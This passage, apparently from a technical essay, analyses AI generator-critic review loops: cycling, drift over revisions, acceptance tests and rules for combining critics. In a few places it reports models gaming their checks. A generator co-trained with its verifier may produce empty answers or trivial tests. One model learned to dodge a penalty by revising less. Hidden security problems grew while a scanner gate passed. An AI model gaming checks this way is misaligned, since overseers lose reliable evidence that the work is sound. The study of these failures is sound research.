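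The clearest cycles appear in *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which a language model wrote programs that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory, with each new program evolved to beat earlier ones. Some of the winners formed cycles in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. When each new program had to face the last ten winners instead of only the latest one, the number of such cycles fell by 77%. This experiment is closer to revision than the others are because the programs changed while the language model stayed the same, although a draft, unlike these programs, has no opponent.

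Other groups reward the critic for helping the generator. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a single model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. The critic's reward depended on whether it identified the faults correctly and, after the first 15 updates, also on how much the revised page improved. They then tested for cycling more directly than anyone else here, although they don't describe it in those terms. They saved the model at three checkpoints in training and paired each saved generator with each saved critic. If the two had been cycling, a later critic should have done worse with some of the generators. Instead, scores rose with later critics for every generator and with later generators for every critic, from 38.4 for the earliest pair to 41.5 for the latest. Three checkpoints over 25 updates could still miss a slow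 cycle.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) likewise rewarded a critic for pointing out a real weakness that the generator then fixed. Updating the two models in turn for three rounds raised the generator's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7. Training the critic once and then leaving it unchanged raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain came from having a well-trained critic rather than from updating it repeatedly. They published scores only for the beginning and end, so a swing in between wouldn't show.

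Freezing even a helpful critic can hurt an agent's performance. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents for tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. With their smaller model, keeping the critic fixed lowered scores on all four tasks, by 5.5 to 14.3 points. On two of them, the agent did worse than one trained without a critic. The agent's typical mistakes changed during training, and the frozen critic probably kept giving advice suited to the old ones.

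When the two sides share interests, they can make each other's work too easy. *V1* (2026) warns that a generator trained together with its verifier may end up producing empty answers, because the verifier earns a high reward for correctly marking them wrong. Wang and colleagues used separate models for code and tests, partly because a single model that writes both, and can see the code, has an incentive to write trivial tests. Verifiers can also collapse when neither side is making the other's work easier. In a method that *CoVerRL* (2026) used for comparison, the verifier ended up rejecting nearly everything, and training it on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers prevented this.

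The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging than the recurrence theorem. Helpful critics brought gains with no visible cycling, and adversarial critics brought gains when the system kept exposing them to earlier rounds. The theorem doesn't contradict these results, because none of the systems meets its conditions. The results may overstate how reliably such training works, because the researchers added safeguards and tuned them until it did, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

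### What carries over to models that don't learn

Most review loops use models whose weights stay fixed, so the results about potential functions and the four-draft cycle apply to them most directly. The *xy* game, the recurrence theorem and the co-training experiments concern models whose weights change. A builder can't set η or average successive weights for a reviewer that only reads a prompt.

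A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a conversation. A critic that sees the earlier rounds may stop repeating a complaint that the generator has ignored, or look for new faults once the generator has fixed the old ones. A critic that always asks for some change can make a loop cycle by itself, and its objective is much the same as an adversarial critic's. The training results suggest that instructing such a critic to help the draft reach approval would work better, but none of these experiments tested that on models with fixed weights.

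A builder can look for this kind of circling by adapting the test that Meng and colleagues used. The builder saves every draft and every round's findings, then checks each draft against the findings from all the rounds. If the loop is making progress, later drafts resolve more of the findings overall. If the fifth draft resolves everything from round 4 but brings back what the critic objected to in round 2, the loop is probably going in circles, even if no two drafts are the same.

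## Drift, and tests that a revision must pass

A generator that fixes one finding often changes other parts of the draft too. If a critic checks those parts, it reports any damage in the next round. Damage that no critic checks for stays in the draft, and later revisions add to it. Drift therefore builds up in the unchecked parts, and this can happen while the number of findings falls.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from scientific writing. A draft cites a paper that doesn't exist, and the generator rewrites a whole block of text to correct the citation. The new citation is real, but the rewrite also wrongly changes the number of layers in a neural network from 12 to 16. A critic that checks only citations would approve the revision. Yang scripted this error to test a safeguard, so it doesn't show how often models make such errors. But Zhu and colleagues found that models change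 much more code than a repair requires, which gives them many opportunities to make them.

Small risks add up over the rounds. Suppose a document contains 20 important facts that no critic checks, and each revision has a 2% chance of spoiling each one. After ten rounds, between three and four of them will be spoiled on average.

### How much a document loses

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured these losses in a setting without critics. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for an edit, then for its reverse. For example, a model had to split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original document. Each model did ten such pairs in a row, with each edit in a fresh conversation.

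A separate program for each kind of document compared the result with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered it a lot. The last column of the table shows the final score each model would have had if every pair of edits had done as much damage as the first.

| Model | Content left after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the initial rate |
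|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The losses slowed in every case, perhaps because the most fragile details went first. A short trial still predicts little, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and these models lost six more points on average with the tools than without them.

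Most review loops involve smaller changes than taking a set of accounts apart, so they should lose less content per round. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying each step, but gives no figures for this.

Python programs were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving them almost perfectly. But these tasks required the model to give back the same program, and code fares much worse when the model has to develop it further.

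In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), 15 coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs to meet new requirements. Complexity became more concentrated in a few places in 77% of the runs, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. Instructions to write good code reduced both problems by up to a third at the start, but the code then deteriorated as fast as without them.

### Ten rounds of "improvement"

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of secure code in C and Java, for tasks such as storing passwords and building database queries. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 revised versions. Each version went back to the model with another request, and no person intervened. Shukla and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities with security scanners and by hand.

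The first revisions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, those from rounds 3 to 7 averaged 4.7, and those from rounds 8 to 10 averaged 6.2. One sample, which resembled the shop's function for looking up orders, began with placeholders in its database queries. After a vague request to improve the code, GPT-4o simplified the queries in round 2 and removed the placeholders. By round 4 it was building the query by joining pieces of text, the same fault as in the shop's first draft.

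Requests for better security did the least harm, but only 27% of those revisions brought a net improvement. Most of the improvements came in the first three rounds and added safeguards such as input checks that the code had lacked. Over the full ten rounds, new and subtler vulnerabilities outweighed these gains. For instance, the model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together.

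Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 small programs in Python and Java. Each program went through ten rounds of revision for each of four kinds of request, making 96 chains of revisions. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to the scanner Semgrep. The paper's rates for the four kinds of request average 41%, so the exact figure is slightly uncertain.

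| Request to GPT-4o | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Make it faster | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve it (no details) | 67 | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 28.6% |

These experiments make decline look more likely than it would be in a well-run review loop. Shukla and colleagues started with code that had no known vulnerabilities, so the vulnerability count could only rise. The model also had to keep changing code that needed no repair. A critic that raised only real problems would have approved the secure code before the first revision.

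The amount of rewriting may matter less than what the rewriting adds. Shukla and colleagues found that code that became more complex tended to have more vulnerabilities (a correlation of 0.64). Chen and colleagues found only very weak correlations (0.07 to 0.16) between the number of lines changed and whether security got worse.

### Do newer models drift less?

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other models, counting only serious vulnerabilities. These increased in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The 43.7% for GPT-4o isn't directly comparable because it included minor vulnerabilities.

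However, when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code before and after, it found that reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, had increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of the chains, depending on the model. These models would seem to have nearly stopped drifting if the code were judged by the scanner alone.

Models from 2026 can also improve their code when they have a precise standard to meet. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five coding assistants, running models that included GPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, build a website's login system. The models then compared their code with a checklist based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and revised whatever fell short. This gave better results than putting the checklist in the original request, though Singh and colleagues scored the results partly against the same guidance.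 The improvement is consistent with the earlier finding that security gains come in the first few rounds, but the study tested only one round of revision, so it doesn't show what would happen in later ones.

Better first drafts don't solve the problem either. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that newer models write safer code, but every model family still produces programs that work but aren't secure. The newest proprietary models were worse than their predecessors at avoiding some memory and integer errors. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that the share of programs both correct and secure fell by 20% to 27% on tasks that took several turns, even for the best models then available, and fell further with more turns. Programs were also less secure when the models wrote only the changed lines instead of the whole program.

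Only a ten-round experiment on the strongest current models would show how much of the GPT-4o result still holds. The evidence suggests that these models introduce fewer obvious vulnerabilities but still lose things that scanners don't measure.

### A scanner as gatekeeper

The usual defence against drift is an *acceptance test*, a check that a revision must pass before it replaces the current draft. If the revision fails, the loop keeps the current draft and the generator tries again.

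Chen and colleagues compared several acceptance tests using GPT-5-Nano. They measured the results with Semgrep, then had Claude Opus 4.5 look for security problems that a scanner would miss, such as a deleted check. They did not use Claude's verdicts to accept or reject revisions.

| Acceptance test | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (scanner) | Chains with more hidden security problems (Claude) |
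|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| The program passes its tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| The scanner finds no new vulnerabilities | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both of these | 0% | 12.5% |
| Four-part test | 0% | 2.1% |

When revisions had to pass the scanner, the scanner's results were perfect, but hidden problems increased in 20.8% of chains, up from 12.5% without the scanner test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their figures don't support this, because the total number of lines added and deleted was about the same with the test (71,348) as without it (71,998).

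The rise may be due to chance. The percentages match a sample of 96 chains, in which case the number with more hidden problems went from 12 to 20. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the scanner had no effect. Adding the program's own tests also brought the share back to 12.5%. It's safer to conclude that a scanner doesn't prevent the problems it can't detect than that it makes them worse.

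Chen and colleagues give three examples of hidden problems. The model created a route that bypassed permission checks when asked to add a shortcut for administrators. It replaced error handling with code that silently ignored errors when asked to make a program faster. It deleted a function that validated user input when asked to simplify a program, although the database queries still used placeholders. The first change is plainly dangerous, but the last removes only a second line of defence, which Cloudflare's security reviewer wouldn't insist on. A reasonable critic might therefore accept some of these hidden problems.

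### The four-part test and its guarantee

The test that reduced hidden problems to 2.1% adds a list of things that revisions may not remove. Chen and colleagues call these *anchors*. They include functions that validate input, code that checks permissions, and rules such as "every database query must use placeholders". For each request, the system works as follows:

1. An agent searches the current program for anchors.
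2. The generator writes a revision. Its instructions include the anchors and the lessons from earlier failures.
3. A gatekeeper checks that the revision passes the program's tests, that the scanner's count hasn't risen, that the numbers of lines added and deleted are within set limits, and that the important anchors are still there.
4. If all four checks succeed, the revision replaces the current program. Otherwise, another agent records what went wrong and the generator tries again.
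5. If the generator uses up its attempts, the system keeps the current program and moves on to the next request.

Chen and colleagues prove that security, measured by the number of vulnerabilities the scanner finds, can't get worse under this procedure. After each request, the system either keeps the old program or accepts a new one in which the scanner finds no more vulnerabilities than in the old one. The count for the final program therefore can't be higher than the count for the first.

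That is the whole proof. It doesn't use the anchors, and it would work equally well for the scanner test alone, which let hidden problems increase in a fifth of the chains. The anchors protect only what the first agent identifies, and losing a low-priority anchor produces only a warning.

Even for vulnerabilities that the scanner can find, the guarantee is fairly weak. V is a total, so a revision may remove one vulnerability and introduce another. A system that rejected every revision would also satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also allows cycles, because two programs with the same V can replace each other forever. Ruling out cycles requires a potential function that improves with every accepted revision.

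The improvement from 12.5% to 2.1%, or from 12 chains to two, is too large to be due to chance. It may still somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the anchors preserve the same kind of defensive code whose loss Claude was counting.

### What to compare a revision with

The proof also depends on allowing no increase. If the test allowed one new vulnerability per revision, ten revisions could add ten. More generally, if a test compares each revision only with the previous draft and allows a difference of up to ε on some measure of unrequested change, *n* revisions can produce a total change of up to *n*ε. Comparing every revision with the original keeps the total within ε, however many rounds there are.

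*ConserveEdit* (2026) applies this idea to editing images over several rounds. Unwanted changes stayed level when each version was compared with the original, but accumulated when it was compared with the latest version. In a loop that accepted edits on a single overall score, 83.5% of the accepted edits exceeded the limit on unwanted change, because progress on the request offset the damage in the score. A builder who wants to protect something should therefore test it separately.

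If the first draft is faulty, a builder can instead specify before the first round what no revision may change, such as the number of layers in Yang's example. *RevGuard* (2026), a document-editing system, fixes such a contract in advance and prevents the edit from altering it. Otherwise a generator could pass by weakening the test, for example by deleting a check it keeps failing.

Yang's system applies an acceptance test to revisions of scientific papers. The generator may replace up to 40 consecutive lines. The new version must compile, and its citations and numbers must appear in approved records. When Qwen3.7-Plus proposed repairs for 192 faulty drafts, the system accepted 144, but the unrelated sentence about the layers did not survive in eight of them. The number check confirms only that each number is genuine, so a revision that swapped two genuine results would pass it.

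The other 48 repairs all failed because the model tried to delete a line in a way the format didn't allow. Adding one line of instructions fixed this and raised the number of faults repaired from 135 to 163. In normal use, the system responds to a rejected edit by rewriting the whole section so that the job can finish, which brings back the risk the test was meant to remove.

### Accepting only improvements

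A stricter rule is to accept a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier draft. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train small models to write web pages. A second model scored each page from screenshots and suggested changes. The next version was sometimes worse even when the suggestions were good.

Li and colleagues first penalized revisions that lowered the score, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They then dropped the penalty and rejected any revision that didn't beat the best score so far. The model could try up to ten times per round, and if every attempt failed, the process ended with the best page so far. This rule raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 25.84 to 27.88 out of 100 on 300 web tasks.

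This is evidence about training rather than review loops, because Li and colleagues used the rule only while the model was learning. After training, the model in its faster mode revised its pages up to three times with no critic and no acceptance test.

Because the score must rise every time, no accepted draft can recur. But if the score is partly random, the rule can accept a revision that is no better than the draft it replaces. Suppose a first draft and ten revisions are all equally good, and each is scored once with some random error. The first draft has a one in eleven chance of scoring highest, so the loop will accept at least one revision ten times out of eleven. ReLook scored each version once and required no minimum margin. A builder whose critic is a language model should probably score both drafts several times, or require a gain larger than the critic's usual variation.

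### Choosing the best draft afterwards

A loop can also run to the end without rejecting any drafts, then return the best one. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tried this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their drafts were prompts that told Llama 3.1 70B how to recognise a symptom in doctors' notes. One critic reviewed the cases a prompt had missed and recommended broader criteria, while another reviewed the false alarms and recommended narrower ones. The system revised each prompt over seven rounds using 200 notes, and they tested the results on 200 others.

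Each prompt's score was its F1, which is 1 when the prompt flags exactly the right notes and 0 when it finds no true cases.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

The share of true brain fog cases that the prompt found swung between 100% and 0%. When it found none, it still classified at least 95% of the notes correctly because hardly any mentioned brain fog, so a critic that checked only accuracy would have approved it. Cagan and colleagues say that performance declined more for rarer symptoms, but it declined more for shortness of breath, the most common of the three, than for chest pain.

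The system already had a safeguard that returned to the earlier prompt for the next revision if a new prompt scored lower than the one before. As described, though, the rule compared only neighbouring rounds. If three prompts scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the third would count as an improvement on the second, and the loop would continue from it even though the first was better. Comparing each prompt with the best so far would have prevented this.

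They then tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that told the system to change direction whenever a revision brought no improvement. For brain fog, this produced the highest score on the notes used for revision (0.47) but zero on the others, because the system had learned the peculiarities of a few cases. The second was a selector that, after all seven rounds, chose the prompt with the best score on the notes used for revision. The chosen prompts scored 0.25, 0.72 and 0.75 on the new notes, well above the round 7 prompts.

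But the selector chose the prompt from round 1 for all three symptoms, so stopping after that round would have given the same results with a fraction of the computation. The selector also missed a much better brain fog prompt from round 2, probably because only about six of the 200 notes (3%) were cases, too few to rank prompts reliably. The experiment is good evidence against returning the last draft by default, but weaker evidence that a selector can find the best one.

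### The cost of never going back

An acceptance test can speed up a loop or leave it stuck, depending on which drafts lead to a good one. The shop's cycle between the letters-only check and the doubled apostrophes took 19 revisions on average to reach the placeholder. An acceptance test that rejected the doubled apostrophes would cut the average to ten, because every revision would start from the letters-only draft and have a one in ten chance of success.

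Now suppose that the generator can find the placeholder only from the doubled-apostrophe draft, perhaps because rewriting the query draws its attention to how the query works. Each time it revises that draft, it has a one in ten chance of finding the placeholder, and otherwise it goes back to the letters-only check. Without a test, a loop that starts from the letters-only draft takes 20 revisions on average to reach the placeholder. With the test, the loop never gets past the letters-only check, so O'Brien never sees his orders.

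The two-part repair in Contrast Security's run would fail a test applied after only the first part, so the builder has to let the generator submit both parts together.

Chen and colleagues found that their four-part test rejected 39% of revisions. The system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when it accepted every revision. Without the record of failures, it rejected 52% of revisions and completed only 66% of the requests. Generators therefore need to be given the reason a revision failed, not just the rejection. Requiring every critic's consent makes a standstill even more likely.

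Li and colleagues likewise acknowledge that accepting only improvements may limit exploration on difficult tasks. One way around this is to let the loop continue through worse drafts while keeping a copy of the best one so far. The worse drafts do no harm if they never reach a user. This approach takes more rounds, and it works only if the score is good enough to rank drafts. The loop should exclude any draft that fails an absolute requirement, such as keeping the permission checks, before ranking the rest, so that a high score elsewhere can't make up for a missing check.

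## Rules for combining the critics' demands

When a loop has several critics, a revision can meet one critic's demands but not another's. The builder then needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns the critics' verdicts into one decision.

Suppose the shop wants to show customers' product reviews on its website, including any bold text and links. The generator can write three drafts:

- Draft A removes all formatting. Nothing harmful gets through, but the bold text and links disappear.
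- Draft B checks each piece of formatting against a list of permitted kinds. It shows every review properly but takes 80 lines of untidy code.
- Draft C puts the review on the page exactly as the customer typed it. This takes one line and usually works, but an attacker could hide a harmful program in a review.

The critics score the drafts out of ten.

| Critic | A | B | C | Order of preference |
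|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 9 | 6 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Correctness | 3 | 8 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Style | 7 | 4 | 9 | C, A, B |

The loop starts with one of these drafts, and the generator keeps offering the other two. The next table applies when each critic always gives the same draft the same score.

| A revision replaces the draft if | Where the loop ends | Can it cycle? | Can it stand still? | Can it sacrifice a critic? |
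|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critics prefer it | Nowhere | Yes | Yes, at a draft no majority would leave | Yes, anyone in the minority |
| Some critic gains and none loses | At the first draft | No | Yes, very easily | Only one the first draft already fails |
| The top-priority critic prefers it | A, if security comes first | No | Yes, if that critic is never satisfied | Yes, any except the first |
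| The total score rises | A | No | Yes, if no revision on offer raises the total | Yes |
| The lowest score rises | B | No | Yes, while the lowest score is stuck | Partly, since higher scores can fall |
| Every score rises | At the first draft | No | Yes | Only one the first draft already fails |

### Majority votes

The correctness and style critics rank C above A, the security and correctness critics rank B above C, and the security and style critics rank A above B. A loop that starts at A moves to C, then to B, then back to A, and each move wins the vote two to one. Such cycles, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, can arise even when every critic is consistent.

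The first of these votes replaces a safe draft with a dangerous one, because two critics that don't judge security outvote the one that does.

Majority voting can do worse when drafts vary in more than one dimension. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a series of majority votes can then lead from almost any draft to almost any other, including one that every critic likes less than the first. The result needs these conditions:

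- Drafts vary continuously in at least two dimensions.
- Every draft loses a majority vote to some other draft.
- Each critic's preferences are continuous, and no two critics have the same preferences even within a small region.
- Critics always vote for the draft they prefer, however small the difference.
- Whoever proposes the revisions can offer any drafts, in any order, for as many votes as it takes.

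A leaflet on benefits and risks shows how this happens. A brevity critic wants 300 words on each, a benefits critic wants 400 on benefits and 300 on risks, and a risks critic wants 300 on benefits and 400 on risks. Each critic prefers whichever version is closer to its ideal, by straight-line distance on a graph of the two word counts.

| Vote | Words on benefits | Words on risks | Critics in favour |
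|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 330 | 330 | |
| 1 | 369 | 369 | Benefits, risks |
| 2 | 369 | 232 | Brevity, benefits |
| 3 | 232 | 232 | Brevity, risks |
| 4 | 467 | 467 | Benefits, risks |
| 5 | 467 | 134 | Brevity, benefits |
| 6 | 134 | 134 | Brevity, risks |
| 7 | 565 | 565 | Benefits, risks |

All three critics prefer the first leaflet to the last. Each round of voting moves the leaflet almost to its mirror image across the line joining two critics' ideals. The exact mirror image would be as far from both ideals as the old leaflet, so a version slightly short of it is closer to both and wins both critics' votes.

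The drafts in the table were chosen to make the review loop wander this far, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, showed how hard it is to move outwards. They measured the voters' disagreement with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half of the ideals on either side. One vote can take a draft at most two radii further from the yolk's centre. In the leaflet example the radius is about 29 words, so the limit is about 59 words per vote. Moving inwards is much easier, since if a draft is more than two radii from the centre, a single vote can take it straight there.

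Limiting the size of edits makes outward moves harder still. If no revision can move a draft more than six radii, a draft ten radii from the centre can get only 0.58 radii further away in one vote, and a draft thirty radii away only 0.2. Outward moves are also smaller when critics have similar ideals, because their yolk is smaller. Requiring critics to clearly prefer a revision before they vote for it helps too. Vote 2 passed only because 232 words on risks is 68 away from the ideal of 300 and 369 is 69 away, a difference few language models would detect. None of these measures prevents small cycles near the centre.

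Some sets of critics do have a draft that no majority would vote to replace. If the number of critics is odd, that draft generally beats every other in a single vote. For an even number, *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) proves that a series of votes can reach that draft from any starting point. The proof requires that there are at least four critics, that each prefers drafts closer to its ideal, and that there is only one draft no majority would replace. But the revision loop won't necessarily follow that series of votes.

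*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) responds to McKelvey's earlier work by considering votes on one dimension at a time. The median of the voters' ideals wins in each dimension, which for this leaflet means 300 words on benefits and 300 on risks. The loop then stops, even though the benefits and risks critics would both prefer 350 words on each, because a change to either length alone would lose the vote.

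### When no critic may lose

A builder can protect minorities by accepting a revision only if it makes no critic worse off and at least one better off. The loop can't cycle under this rule, because returning to an earlier draft would undo at least one critic's gain.

Among A, B and C, however, every change makes some critic worse off, so the loop keeps whichever draft it started with. If it started with C, switching to B would close the security hole and show more reviews correctly, but the style critic alone would block the switch because B's code is untidy.

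Letting critics veto only the final draft is safer than letting them veto each revision. The generator can then go through drafts that some critics dislike, as long as the last one satisfies everyone. But this veto doesn't stop cycling, and if the critics' demands are incompatible, the loop never produces an acceptable draft.

### A fixed order of priority

The builder can also rank the critics. The loop then ends at A if security comes first, at B if correctness does, and at C if style does. The other critics matter only when the top-ranked critic scores versions equally, which rarely happens if its scores are detailed.

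A pass mark gives the other critics more influence. Suppose the security critic only requires a score of at least 5, and the correctness critic chooses among the drafts that pass. C fails, and the correctness critic chooses B. This seems the most sensible result for the shop, because B has no serious security problem and is the only draft that shows every review properly.

Comparing drafts on security only when their security scores differ by a clear margin can bring back the cycle. Suppose the rule picks the draft with the higher security score when the difference is at least two points, and the one with the higher style score otherwise. Draft D scores 5 for security and 1 for style, E scores 4 and 2, and F scores 3 and 3. E replaces D on style, F replaces E on style, and D then replaces F on security. A fixed pass mark can't produce this cycle, because every draft has to meet the same standard.

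Builders find it hard to avoid giving one critic the final say, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem helps explain why. Suppose a rule uses only the critics' rankings of three or more drafts. If it must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and compare any two drafts without regard to the others, it has to follow a single critic's ranking. The theorem does not apply to rules that use scores, because these also consider how much better one draft is than another.

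### Adding up the scores

With equal weights, A's total is 19, B's is 18 and C's is 16, so the loop ends at A. It can't cycle because the total rises with every accepted revision.

The total means little unless the critics use comparable scales. If the style critic tripled its scores by marking out of 30, C would win with 34 points to A's 33. The weights matter just as much, since doubling the weight on correctness makes B the winner. Leaving the weights equal is also a choice by the builder, and in this example it means customers lose their bold text and links.

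The scores also have to be stable. Suppose the correctness critic gives B 10 on one reading and 8 on the next. B's total is 20 the first time, so B replaces A, and 18 the second time, so A replaces B. Storing each draft's first score prevents this but makes any mistake in that score permanent.

Asking a critic which of two drafts is better avoids the problem of scales, but the answers may be inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model and the quality it was judging, 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle, in which the model preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. On average, no more than about 4% of the 56 possible groups of three summaries formed a cycle. Still, a single critic that compares drafts in pairs can evidently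 make a revision loop cycle by itself.

Scores can't form such cycles, but they may carry little information. Gupta and Kumar also had the models score summaries from 1 to 5, then calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to contain the human score 90% of the time. For fluency and factual consistency, the range covered almost the whole scale. The models were fairly small and old, and nearly all the summaries were fluent, so there were few differences in fluency to detect. Even so, a builder should check that a critic's scores follow human judgments before combining them with other scores.

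Choosing the draft with the highest total can also rule out a compromise. Suppose two critics give one draft 9 and 1, another 1 and 9, and a third 4 and 4. However the builder weights the critics, one of the lopsided drafts will have a higher total than the balanced one, because the lopsided drafts average 5 from each critic.

### Raising the lowest score

The worst-score rule accepts a revision only if the lowest of the critics' scores rises. In the shop example, the lowest scores are 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the loop ends at B, the balanced draft.

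Choosing the draft with the highest minimum score protects whichever critic is least satisfied, but sometimes leaves the others much less satisfied. A draft with scores of 5, 5 and 5 would replace one with 10, 10 and 4. The rule also gives harsh critics more power. If the style critic halved all its scores, draft B's lowest score would drop to 2 and the loop would end at draft A instead.

If the loop accepts only revisions that raise the lowest score, a critic that can't be satisfied stops all progress. Suppose the style critic never gives more than 4, and its 4 is the draft's lowest score. The loop would then reject even a revision that raised security from 5 to 10. The builder can partly fix this by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and the third-lowest when those are equal too.

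### Looking for edits that help everyone

A method from multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of pursuing several goals at once, can find changes that improve every score. It applies when a draft is represented as numbers and small changes to those numbers have small effects on the scores.

For each critic *i*, let *g*ᵢ be an arrow pointing in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Let *d* be the shortest weighted average of these arrows, where the weights are zero or more and sum to 1. If *d* isn't zero, it is a *common-improvement direction*, meaning that a small enough step along it raises every critic's score.

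The proof uses the right angle from alternating projections. The possible averages form a convex set, and *d* is the point of that set nearest to zero. The angle at *d* between the directions to zero and to any *g*ᵢ is therefore at least 90°, which gives

*g*ᵢ · *d* ≥ |*d*|².

The left side is the rate at which critic *i*'s score rises along *d*, so every score rises at a rate of at least |*d*|².

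Suppose one critic wants more words on benefits, which gives the arrow (1, 0), and another wants fewer on benefits and more on risks, which gives (−0.6, 0.8). The shortest weighted average of the two arrows weights them equally, so *d* = (0.2, 0.4). The generator should add two words on risks for every word it adds on benefits, which raises both scores at the same rate. If the arrows pointed in exactly opposite directions, *d* would be zero. The loop would stop at the first such point it reached, so the result would depend on the first draft.

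Text has no such arrows, and no small steps lead from A to B. But a builder can ask the generator for an edit that every critic would welcome, then have the critics check it. The placeholder in the shop's first function was such an edit. For the reviews, the generator might propose a draft that uses a well-tested library to clean up formatting with one line of code. If all three critics preferred that draft to A, B and C, every rule in the table would accept it from any starting point, and the cycle among A, B and C would end. Better proposals can therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

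### Merging findings before the edit

The critics can also resolve their disagreements before the generator revises the work. This might have helped Contrast Security's generator, whose reviewers described one repair in three ways. It also prevents the generator from carrying out two requests that make sense separately but not together.

In *Adversarial Review*, a reviewer and a second model that checks the reviewer's report can discuss an unchanged draft for up to five rounds. If they agree immediately that the draft has no faults, the loop ends. Otherwise, the generator edits the draft and they begin a new discussion.

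The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role in the programming and reviewing tests. The results below also cover MARS, a system with three independent reviewers and a model that decides between them.

| Method | Programming problems solved (of 105) | Hard problems solved (of 57) | Match with human reviews (F1) | Repairs to real software that passed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | | 71.6% |
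| One reviewer | 77% | 36 | 0.495 | |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 | 0.503 | |
| MARS | 82% | 39 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 | 0.457, then 0.533 | 75.2% |

Adding a second independent reviewer didn't help, but having two models discuss the review did. The lead over MARS on programming is only about five problems, so it could be luck. On real software, Adversarial Review produced 18 more successful repairs out of 500 than no review, but used about 4.5 times as much text.

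When a second model checked the reviewer's findings, the resulting reviews at first matched those of human reviewers least well. In one case the second model raised a genuine concern, but gave in when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. The paper calls this "false consensus". Under new rules, the second model had to agree, cite code that contradicted a finding, or state a doubt it couldn't prove, which the reviewer then had to settle by citing code. These rules raised the score from 0.457 to 0.533. They were a response to failures on the same 100 proposed code changes used for scoring, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

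The discussion can also make a draft drift. In one repair, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The second model didn't reject the question as irrelevant, so the generator added code that nobody had requested, and the repair failed its tests. In another case, the second model noticed that the reviewer had missed the underlying cause of a bug. The resulting repair was about 20 lines long and passed, while those by MARS and the unreviewed model were 50 and 45 lines long and failed.

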